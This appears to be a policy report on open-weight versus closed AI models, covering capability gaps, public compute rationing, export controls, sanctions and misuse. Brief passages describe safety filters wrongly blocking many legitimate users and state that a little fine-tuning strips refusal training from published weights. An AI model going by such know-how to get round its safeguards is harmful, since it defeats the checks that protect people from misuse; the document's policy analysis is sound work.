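Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at three months.

Later estimates are similar. On 1 September, Mozilla put the gap at 5 points and noted that it reopens with each new round of closed models. Hugging Face put the lag at two to five months in its autumn report, according to *Open source*, a page on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI.

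The true lag may be longer, because developers can tune their models for public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the gap is almost twice what the public ones show, which would turn four months into seven or eight. It also notes that the private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies that may run the open models badly. Epoch's specialised tests, including those of cyber skills, also show longer lags of six or seven months.

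All these figures are for open-weight models, and fully open ones are much further behind. An engineer at the Swiss company Artificialy estimated that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Sieker and colleagues want governments to make sure at least one fully open model stays close to the frontier. By this estimate, fully open models are far from it, and the Apertus team says it isn't trying to compete with frontier models.

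Money explains much of the difference. A training run of 10²⁷ operations uses about 140 times as much computing as Apertus 1.5 did. But Apertus also trails open-weight models of its own size, so computing can't be the whole explanation. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that a truly open-source developer has to leave out some data, and that this affects performance. A company that publishes only weights doesn't have to show what data it used.

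### The case for release

The strongest practical reason to want a model's weights is to avoid depending on a supplier. The Swiss canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents, and its migration office, which handles personal papers in several languages, benefits most. The canton doesn't have to send those papers to a foreign company. No supplier can withdraw the canton's copy or raise its price, and a change in another country's export rules wouldn't stop it from running.

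Published weights give a country less independence if it needs a new model every year. A government that replaces an American service with Chinese weights still depends on Chinese companies to publish the next version. Models from Chinese laboratories generated 75% of the tokens on OpenRouter over two weeks in late 2026, compared with 17% for American ones, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026).

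Publishing the model also lets people fine-tune it for their own languages, including those with so few paying customers that commercial developers have little to gain from serving them. About 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, and the data cover more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh. AI Singapore has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages. But a rule that all training data must be public could go too far, because it would stop small language communities from keeping control of their recordings. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, for example, is building speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

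Publication also lets outsiders check and correct a model. After DeepSeek released R1, the American company Perplexity published a version without the Chinese censorship. That partly answers Basu's worry about censorship in Chinese models, although a customer first has to notice the problem and know how to fix it. Finding the source of a fault requires the training data. Teo says AI Singapore chose Apertus because researchers sometimes need to know exactly which data went into a model.

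An open model may still not be good enough to use. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city, and found that the model's answers too often went beyond the sources. Liip thinks version 1.5 is better but has not yet used Apertus for a client.

A developer also can't correct copies that other people already have. The Swiss team accepts requests to delete personal data and advises users to download new weights every six months so that the deletions take effect. It can't make them do this, or stop someone from using an old copy to cause harm.

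## Sharing hosted models and computing time

The operator of a hosted model can correct it for every user on the same day, which the publisher of a downloadable model cannot do, but the operator has limited computing time to share. When demand exceeds capacity, an open project has to ration that time, and how it does so largely determines who benefits.

### Ways to ration a full machine

The simplest way to allocate computing time is to raise the price until demand matches supply. Users don't have to apply, but the chips go to whoever can pay most. A government can subsidise the price, but then more people want machine time than can have it, and officials have to choose among them in some other way. The Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) says that users then give up time and flexibility instead of money.

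A first-come, first-served queue favours applicants who hear about it early and can write an application quickly. The Spanish supercomputing centre CESGA reported that a European call for small firms working on generative AI reached its limit of 250 proposals in less than 24 hours, so a firm that read the announcement two days later had no chance, however good its idea.

Under peer review, experts pick the best projects. This suits science, but it takes a lot of work and favours established teams. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed the people who run Britain's public research computers, who said a review could take 60 to 100 hours of staff time. At DiRAC, a service for physicists and astronomers, reviewers judge about 67 applications a round, once for the science and again for the computing. Getting computing time this way is hardest for early-career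 researchers without a well-known supervisor and for biologists and social scientists with little experience of large computers.

Equal quotas protect people who would lose under the other methods, but they leave machines idle if some members can't use theirs. Reserved shares protect a chosen group in the same way. The US Department of Energy sets aside 10% to 30% of the time on its largest research computers for one programme, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). The programme takes back some of projects' unused hours on two fixed dates a year and gives them to others, while DiRAC's credits expire every quarter.

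Most public centres combine several methods of sharing computing time. Under the rules of the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), large requests go through peer review, and everyone else may use whatever capacity is available, with no guaranteed amount.

An approved user still has to wait for a free machine. A program called a scheduler gives each waiting job a score, roughly:

priority = a × time waited + b × fair share + c × job size + d × service tier

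The fair-share term falls as a user uses more computing time. Administrators set the weights a, b, c and d, which determine whether a student's short test goes ahead of a laboratory's month-long run. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated a crowded machine with artificial jobs modelled on the records of an American cluster. Jobs waited an average of 113 minutes when run strictly in order of arrival, and 81 minutes when the score included their size. With the cluster's real records, in which only a quarter of the machine was busy, the choice of rule made almost no difference.

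Users also request more time than they need, because the scheduler stops any job that runs past the time requested. Most centres charge for the chips a user reserves, even if the chips sit idle, so their records can't show how much of the rationed time was useful.

### Europe, the United States and India

EuroHPC, an EU body with 37 participating states, buys supercomputers jointly with the countries that host them. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024 and mostly shares machines that universities already run. India's government pays part of the bill when approved users rent chips from private companies.

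| | EuroHPC's AI calls for industry | NAIRR pilot | IndiaAI compute portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Small firms and start-ups in eligible countries | Researchers and teachers working in the US | Indian start-ups, small firms, researchers and public bodies |
| Quick route | Up to 50,000 chip-hours, decided in 4 working days | A small trial award, decided in 2 weeks | Under 5,000 chip-hours, approved monthly |
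| Larger requests | Evaluation, with two deadlines a month | Peer review, up to 3 months | Committee review |
| Price to the user | Free | Free | About ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) per chip-hour |

Europe's quick route to computing time works as a queue. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers 50,000 chip-hours for at most three months, enough to run about 23 chips continuously for that period. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), researchers can apply through a separate call with about a month of peer review, and the largest scientific projects wait six months. Some non-EU countries are also eligible. For the older machines, EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories, including Tunisia, Israel, Ukraine and Britain.

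Start-ups get a small part of the time on each EuroHPC supercomputer. Host countries keep some of the time, and EuroHPC gets the rest. Start-ups may use up to 30% of EuroHPC's share, according to slides from Adra (2025), a European association for AI, data and robotics. On Karolina, a Czech machine, EuroHPC's share is 35%, according to IT4Innovations, the centre that runs it. If the 30% limit applies there, start-ups can use at most about a tenth of Karolina's time.

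Applicants to the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot write three pages, which at least two reviewers read. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, explain that applicants need not be US citizens but must work through an eligible US organisation. Commercial firms can apply only in some cases. A common reason for rejection is that the request for chips doesn't follow from the planned experiments. One request they present as a good example is for 50,000 chip-hours on one machine, for 200 training runs.

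The NAIRR pilot has few modern chips for a national scheme. The sites on its list had 1,360 chips of Nvidia's H100 class in September 2025, and they also serve other programmes. Companies donate additional computing time. The cloud firm Voltage Park contributed a million H100-hours, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), but offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service were "on pause" at the time. A scheme that relies on donations can't guarantee computing time a year ahead. In 2026 the NSF, the American science funding agency, set up a permanent operations centre in San Diego to turn the pilot into lasting infrastructure.

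India has far more chips, over 38,000, but much of the capacity has been idle. In February 2026 Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research group, counted just over 300 users and 15,114 chips in use, about 38% of the total. It suspects that paperwork keeps people away. Researchers, for example, need an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each) or an equivalent record. The hardware and lease terms may also contribute. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, says many of the chips are better suited to running models than to training large ones. Another adviser complained that leases end after seven days, which is risky for a fine-tuning run that might take longer.

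Award rates are hard to find. EuroHPC had awarded 145 million node-hours (a node is one server, usually with several chips) to 2,334 projects by late 2025, according to EuroHPC JU (2025), and NSF counts more than 800 NAIRR projects, but neither total shows how many applicants failed. India's figures allow a rough calculation for its most generous offer, which pays the full computing cost for start-ups that train general-purpose models, against 40% for other work, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. More than 500 teams sent proposals and the government chose 12 in the first two phases, according to its Press Information Bureau, a rate of about 2.4%.

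Indian experts disagree about whether that is too few. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh that the country should concentrate its subsidised chips on a few strong players, because greater scale brings disproportionate gains at the frontier. Subbarao would first give small, easily obtained amounts of computing time to researchers working on safety and on India's many languages, and then more to start-ups that show results. Balaji's approach makes sense for a country that wants its own frontier model, but much less sense for a scheme whose purpose is openness, since more than 60% of the start-ups asking for the subsidised chips want to run models rather than train them.

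Training a model on a public computer doesn't automatically make the model public. NAIRR requires researchers to share their results openly. EuroHPC's general conditions require users only to acknowledge the support, write a report and help with publicity. The Takshashila Institution notes that India doesn't require users to publish the models or data they make with subsidised chips. Sieker and colleagues want governments to attach public-interest conditions to computing time. Such conditions would probably drive away some companies, but without them taxpayers may fund a model and then have to pay to use it.

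### An equal share for each of 193 states

If a treaty body owned 10,000 modern chips and kept them busy 90% of the time, they would provide about 79 million chip-hours a year (10,000 × 8,760 × 0.9). An equal split among the 193 members of the United Nations would give each about 408,000 chip-hours, the same as about 47 chips running day and night.

OpenAI has never disclosed how much computing it used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A modern chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory, but perhaps 40% of that in a real training run because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Training GPT-4 on such chips would therefore take about 14 million chip-hours (2 × 10²⁵ ÷ [4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600]).

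| Task | Chip-hours | What one state's yearly share covers |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small model (8 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens) | 67,000 | Six models |
| Run one copy of Kimi K3 all year on 16 chips | 140,000 | Two copies, and most of a third |
| Repeat the fine-tuning that produced DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 | Nearly three times |
| Repeat the training of Apertus 1.5 | 5 million | 8% |
| Train a model of GPT-4's estimated size | 14 million | 3% |
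| Train a model with 10²⁷ operations | 690 million | 0.06% |

An equal share is thus enough for a state to adapt an existing model to a national language, test it and run it for civil servants, but not to train a large model. A GPT-4-sized run would take 34 years of one state's hours, though the whole cluster could do five such runs in a year. Each of the EU's planned gigafactories would have more than 100,000 chips and cost €4 billion to €5 billion, but even a 193rd of its yearly computing time would cover only 29% of a GPT-4-sized run.

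Giving every state an equal share would also give people very unequal shares. If India and Tuvalu used their hours to run a model like DeepSeek's V3, each could produce about eight billion 1,000-token answers a year, optimistically assuming that chips serve answers as efficiently as they train models. That would be about 2,000 answers a day for each of Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people, but only five or six a year for each Indian. Dividing the cluster by population instead would give every person on Earth 34 seconds a year on one chip. India's share would then be almost exactly enough for one GPT-4-sized training run, and Tuvalu's would be about 96 hours on a single chip.

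States could pool their shares, but training one model of GPT-4's size would take the shares of 34 states, and they would have to agree on what to build. Slightly more states than that have signed the WAICO agreement. The treaty body could also reserve a fifth of the machine for one joint run each year, which would leave each state with about 327,000 hours. If it published the resulting weights, states that were outvoted on the design could still use their own hours to adapt the model. This arrangement seems a better use of scarce chips than 193 separate attempts.

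Some states would have no engineers to use their hours. A rule that unused time expires, like DiRAC's, would keep the chips busy but take the most time from the countries with the least expertise. Letting states sell their time would at least pay them for it. But at $1.50 per chip-hour, a year's share is worth only about $613,000, which most governments could afford on their own. The share is worth more to a country that commercial suppliers won't serve or that needs guaranteed hours every year.

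### Different safeguards for different users

A project that hosts its own model can also vary what each user may do with it. It runs one set of weights for everyone, and a filter checks requests and answers against rules that depend on the account. An anonymous visitor might get help with ordinary programming, a customer with a verified identity might also get answers about known security flaws, and a vetted security firm might get help testing whether a flaw can be exploited. If the weights are published, the developer can't enforce these rules, because users can remove the filter.

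Access tiers are useful because filters make mistakes. Suppose a million people ask security questions in a month, 100 of them mean harm, and the filter stops 99% of harmful requests but also 5% of legitimate ones. It stops 99 attackers and about 50,000 legitimate users. If the operator can identify the professionals, it can loosen the filter for them and keep it strict for everyone else. But access then depends on having credentials that the operator recognises. NAIRR applies a mild version of this check by refusing applications from personal email addresses, which is a real barrier for independent researchers but not for professors.

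A provider's approval may also not be enough to give researchers access. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing, including Anthropic's verification programme for life-science organisations. Nine stated who may apply, but six didn't say how long access lasts, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone had used it. The chemist Olga Lavinda, who wrote the paper, had won a 25-seat Claude workspace for her laboratory. Her university required staff to ask the IT department before adopting even free AI products, and 18 days after she asked, she had received only an automatic ticket. This is one case, reported by the applicant herself, and two AI-assisted readings of the programmes' terms disagreed on several finer points. Even so, programmes could easily adopt her proposal to report how many awards lead to actual use and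 how long that takes.

### Who received Mythos and Astra

The tightest restrictions of 2026 were on models that are very good at breaking into computers. In April Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, because the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave access to eleven partners so that they could repair their own systems first: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access.

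All eleven named partners are based in the United States, and none is a government. People elsewhere still benefit, since a hospital in Nairobi is safer when Microsoft repairs Windows. But a ministry that wrote its own tax software couldn't use Mythos to check it unless Anthropic admitted the ministry too. Rivals of the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also had a commercial reason to object.

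OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra much more widely available in September, but paying ChatGPT users were to get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to admit more users and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. The Next Web reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early copy with the cyber filters switched off. Few other governments have an institute that can run such tests.

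Cambodia and Iran asked through WAICO for better access to AI models in general, not to Mythos or Astra specifically. A WAICO vote wouldn't give either country access to those two, because Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets it.

The best argument for a restricted release is that repairs take time and attackers need only one flaw. That advantage is temporary, because open-weight models lag the best closed ones by only six or seven months on Epoch AI's tests of cyber skills. If that pattern holds, criminals and the countries that were left out will be able to download something comparable within a year. The delay helps everyone if the chosen partners use it to fix software that others depend on, but it does little for organisations whose software none of the partners maintain. That is a good reason to let public bodies from many countries apply for access, with published criteria and a right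 to an answer.

### What OpenAI offers governments

A government can also negotiate directly with a company. In May 2025 OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries (OpenAI, 2025). It would help build data centres in partner countries, supply a version of ChatGPT adapted to local language and culture, work on security, and raise a fund for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the company's programme of very large data centres, and thereby in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI said it would coordinate the partnerships with the American government.

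Eleven countries had signed up with OpenAI by January 2026, each on different terms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. Secondary schools across Estonia are adopting ChatGPT Edu, a version for education. OpenAI is developing data centres with partner firms in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, and will be the centres' first customer. South Korea is discussing a flood and drought warning system with the company.

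Estonia gets a good model without paying to train one, and a data centre within a country can keep its citizens' records under local law. But OpenAI's published offer doesn't include a copy of the weights, a vote on what the company builds or withdraws, or a promise of a fixed amount of computing time. OpenAI keeps control of the model and its safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* describes the plan as cooperation under American leadership, with funding from both sides.

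A government that owns the building has some leverage over OpenAI because it controls the land, electricity and permits. It could also run other models on the chips if the contract allows it, or if a local company owns the chips and OpenAI is only a tenant. A government that signs up only for ChatGPT has less leverage. Estonia could switch to a published model if the terms became unacceptable, but its schools would need somewhere to run it, and teachers would have to rebuild their lessons around it.

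## Laws that limit who may be served

A government order can also make a hosted model unavailable. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

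Two weeks later the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Fable became available again on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported that month. The government never published the order in the Federal Register, its official journal for new rules.

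The order was an export control, a law that restricts what may leave a country, including software and technical knowledge. Sanctions restrict dealings with particular countries, organisations and people, and can forbid providing even a user account. An open project has to comply with both, and permission under one doesn't count under the other.

### What American law controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American export regulations. At the end of November 2026 they treated the parts of an AI project very differently:

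| Part | Position under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Licence needed for China, other restricted countries and five countries added in November |
| Closed weights | No general rule aimed at them, but BIS can require a licence by letter |
| Published weights | Outside the regulations |
| Use of a hosted model | Not an export under BIS's earlier advice, but the June letter treated it as one |
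| Rented computing time | Licence needed for large amounts supplied to companies from restricted countries |

Under section 734.7 of the export regulations, software or technology counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from an open website. Published material, apart from some encryption software, falls outside the regulations, so a developer needs no licence to publish model weights. In the 1990s programmers argued in court that controls on encryption code violated free speech, and the government relaxed those controls before the Supreme Court could rule on the question. It is still unsettled whether a file of weights is speech in the same sense.

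An American project might lose the exception if its licence copied Kimi K3's conditions for large hosting companies, because those conditions restrict how others pass the model on. A standard licence such as Apache 2.0 avoids that risk.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control closed weights directly through BIS's AI Diffusion Rule, which covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Sending their weights to any country would have required a licence, and BIS would have refused most applications outside a group of favoured countries. The rule left out published weights, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains. It also left out closed models trained with less computation than the largest published one, so each larger open release would have exempted more closed models.

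The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026. Closed weights are still subject to the general regulations and to sanctions, so an American company can't freely send them to Iran. BIS can also restrict a particular company's models without a general rule, as it did in the June letter. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, has asked a court to cancel the letter, arguing in part that the department exceeded its powers.

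### Chips that stay under American rules abroad

A project outside the United States is still subject to American law if it uses chips under American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has loosened some of these controls and tightened others. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse to license certain chips for China, and BIS now judges those applications case by case. The conditions include checks by the buyer to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips (Federal Register, 2026).

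The rule of 19 November deals with that remote use. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access to Advanced Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. An operator that already has the chips also needs a licence before it starts such a service, and operators already providing one have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

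BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch calculated a similar figure, 750.

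Suppose the treaty body with 10,000 chips divides its machine time equally among 193 states. Each state gets the equivalent of about 52 chips, far below the limit. But TechCrunch counts 22 restricted countries, and their shares add up to about 1,140 chips. If all 22 gave their time to domestic companies, the treaty body would need an American licence, even with its cluster in Geneva. The published summaries refer only to companies, so time used by ministries and universities may not count.

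Law firms don't fully agree on which countries are restricted. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes Cambodia. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) says that BIS took Cambodia off the list in February.

The legal basis of the remote-use rule is also open to challenge. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity wasn't an export, because the provider sends no chip or software to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this support implied it needed a change in the law first.

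### China's draft controls on models

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and science proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of models that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, have at least two trillion weights, or rank in the world's top ten in certain capabilities. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would also ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and offered as services.

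The bans and licences are still proposals, and public comments on them closed on 15 November. But since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies before making them. These transfers include licensing technology held in China for use abroad.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so it meets the size test. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts four such Chinese models and finds that none has reached 10²⁶ operations. Alibaba plans larger models, with five to ten trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

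The draft exempts technology that is already public, so K3's weights would stay free to download. Publishing a new model of that size would need a licence, which the ministry says it would grant automatically, in most cases as soon as the developer applied. American law requires no licence to publish such a model. An automatic licence would be a small burden on developers while the government favours open models, but it would give officials an easy way to stop a release if they changed their minds.

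So far they have allowed releases. 玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and completed their open releases. Foreigners could keep using restricted models over the internet, since the ministry doesn't regard that as exporting the technology, but installing such a model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export. The ministry promises to make it easier for WAICO members to export to each other when the exports are needed for training, sharing technology or writing common rules, but it hasn't explained how.

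### The EU's duties on open models

The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, but it doesn't restrict who may download a model. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep the documentation or inform other firms, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

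The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out this relief for licences that restrict commercial use or limit the number of users. Apertus's Apache licence should qualify, although its separate use policy complicates the matter. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't, because of its terms for large companies.

Open models lose the relief if they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

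Training Apertus 1.5 took about 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵. Kimi K3 would reach the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens (10²⁵ ÷ [6 × 104 billion]). That is slightly less text than Apertus used, so Kimi K3 has probably crossed it. A model trained with 10²⁷ operations would be at 100 times the threshold.

A company can meet most of these duties before it publishes a model, but reporting incidents is harder because it can't see what people do with their own copies. Some developers have chosen to exclude Europeans instead. Meta, which had complained that European regulation was unpredictable, released its Llama 4 models in 2025 under a licence that gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to use them.

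### A researcher in Tehran

Consider a computer scientist at an Iranian university that isn't on any sanctions list, though some Iranian universities are. Iran is a founding member of WAICO, but the United States bans most trade with it. The scientist wants to download published weights, open a hosted account, receive computing time and join a project's technical committee. What she may do depends on who runs the project:

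| Step | American non-profit | Swiss public project | Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download published weights | Probably lawful | Generally lawful | Lawful |
| Open a hosted account | Usually needs a US licence | Generally lawful | Lawful under the draft |
| Receive computing time | Needs a US licence | Uncertain if the chips are American | Uncertain if the chips are American |
| Join a technical committee | Uncertain; depends on the work | Generally lawful, but risky for American members | Lawful for public material; other technology may need a licence |

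"Generally lawful" assumes that the work has no connection with weapons and that nobody involved is on a European or Swiss sanctions list.

For a user in Iran, downloading the model is the easiest step legally. American export rules don't cover published weights, and a 1988 law stops the president from using the main sanctions powers to block trade in "informational materials". The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American sanctions, applies that law only to material that already exists. This includes a finished file, but not a model fine-tuned at the user's request. No court appears to have decided whether weights count as informational material, so the operator of an American website might still block Iranian visitors as a precaution.

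American companies may not export services to Iran without a licence, and a hosted account counts as a service. OFAC has issued a general licence, which companies can use without applying, for internet services such as chat, online learning and automatic translation. A translation tool built on a language model might qualify, but a general assistant that also writes software might not. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Iran. A Swiss or Chinese provider could legally give someone in Iran an account, though sanctions on Iranian banks would make it hard to pay for.

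Computing time from an American centre would also be a service to Iran. So would time from a European company that Americans own or control, because the Iran sanctions bind such companies too. An independent Swiss centre would have a stronger legal case, because one academic would use far less than the amount in the November rule, and BIS's older advice suggests that lending her machine time isn't an export. But the centre needs American permission for its next chips and might refuse her rather than risk losing its supply. A Chinese company using American chips would face the same risk.

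Whether an Iranian researcher may sit on the committee depends on what its members do. All members can usually discuss published papers safely, but sharing unpublished designs with her would be an export to Iran. An American member who helped her with her own model might be providing a service, even if the committee met in Geneva. OFAC allows some joint work on academic publications, but that permission doesn't clearly cover running a software project.

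### The Russian maintainers of Linux

In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's leading developers, removed about a dozen people from its list of official maintainers, who review and approve changes to particular parts of the code. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. He cited "various compliance requirements", and most of those removed had Russian email addresses. He said they could return if they provided enough documentation, but didn't say what it had to show.

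Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the change. James Bottomley, another senior developer, later relayed the lawyers' rule that nobody could be listed as a maintainer if their employer was on an American sanctions list, or if a listed company owned or controlled it. He explained that much of the project's infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States and therefore subject to American law.

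The removed maintainers could still download, change and run Linux, because its licence lets anyone do so, but they lost their formal role in deciding what went into the official version. An open AI project could likewise keep its weights available in a sanctioned country while removing that country's engineers from its committees. Without a procedure set in advance, those engineers might learn the reason only after losing their positions, as the Linux maintainers did.

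### Four ways to keep access open

A project can choose its host country. RISC-V International, which maintains a free standard for designing processors, moved its legal home from Delaware to Switzerland in 2020 because members outside the United States worried about political disruption. Its standard was already public, so the move mainly protected its committees. A computing project would gain less from moving, since American rules apply to the chips wherever they are. In November, the United States added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its licence requirement. A multinational laboratory in Singapore would now need a licence for its chips, while an American cloud company there could avoid one by filing monthly reports.

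A treaty can give an organisation immunity from national courts. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, relied on its special status when it sent computers to North Korea and Iran. Outside reviewers found in 2012 that American export law didn't bind WIPO itself, though they strongly criticised the shipments. But an American bank had blocked a payment for one of the shipments. An AI laboratory's immunity likewise wouldn't cover its suppliers and banks unless their governments agreed to it.

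Permission from the country that imposes the controls solves more of the problem. GitHub, an American code-sharing site, restricted accounts in Iran in 2019 and restored full service there after obtaining an OFAC licence in January 2021. A general licence would be better for a treaty body, because it could cover researchers from all member states from the start. The host country could promise one in the founding agreement. The United States could still cancel or narrow such a licence later, but negotiating it would at least show members which countries the United States was willing to let the body serve.

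Mirrors, which are identical copies kept in several countries, are the cheapest protection. Even Kimi K3 fits on a single large disk, so a university can easily keep a copy. If an American website blocked Iranian users, they could download the model from a Swiss or Brazilian one. Mirrors protect only what the project has already published, so a project that wants to serve people in sanctioned countries also needs a licence to offer them accounts, computing time and places on its committees.

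### Security and a divided field

Supporters of controls argue that countries with enough chips to lead in AI can also insist on safety. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks the US government to strengthen export controls and close loopholes, and calls leadership in computing "a frontier safety strategy". It argues that with enough computing power of its own, the United States could test and govern the strongest systems when national security required it. OpenAI also benefits when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the official purpose of American chip controls is narrower. They are meant to limit China's access to advanced chips, its ability to make them and its use of them for AI.

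Chip controls seem to have limited the size of Chinese training runs. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, no more than the estimate for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Yet Kimi K3 performs almost as well as the best closed models, and anyone can download it. So the controls have slowed Chinese companies but have not stopped foreigners from getting strong models.

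Critics say that controls divide the world into competing technology blocs. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarises the views of a Chinese research institute, which contrasts China's "non-discriminatory" open models with American controls on the strongest weights. The institute criticised the United States for restricting the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That comparison is now out of date, because BIS never enforced the restriction and has withdrawn it, while China has since proposed the same threshold for its own models.

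Events on both sides give the critics better evidence. After the Linux removals, Russia's digital ministry said it would seek cooperation with developers in friendly countries. The June order cut off America's allies as well as its rivals, and French President Macron warned at the G7 summit that a country which could "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt its own AI companies too. China's draft creates a similar worry for those who depend on Chinese weights. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, says Indian businesses can't be sure of getting future releases. ChinaTalk adds that the draft gives Chinese developers a reason to publish their largest models before the final rule takes effect.

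How much a control divides the field depends largely on how precisely a government writes it. The November rule has a public threshold, so a data centre in Kenya can calculate whether it needs a licence. This rule does not require one for serving small users from restricted countries. The June letter had no threshold, applied to every foreigner and took effect without warning. A ministry choosing a model after that had good reason to prefer one it could download, even if a hosted model was better.

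## Misuse when anyone can use the model

Anyone who downloads a model, whether a ministry or a criminal, can keep using it whatever a foreign government or supplier decides. The operator of a hosted model can block a criminal's requests, close the account and tell the police, but a developer that has published the weights can do none of this when the model runs on other people's machines.

Anthropic found that some customers had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which the attackers used an AI agent to coordinate the work. Monitoring didn't prevent either case from starting, but it let Anthropic find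 the customers and cut them off.

Safeguards are also weaker when weights are published, because users can run the model without the operator's filters. The developer can train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but this mostly leaves the underlying ability in place, so a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

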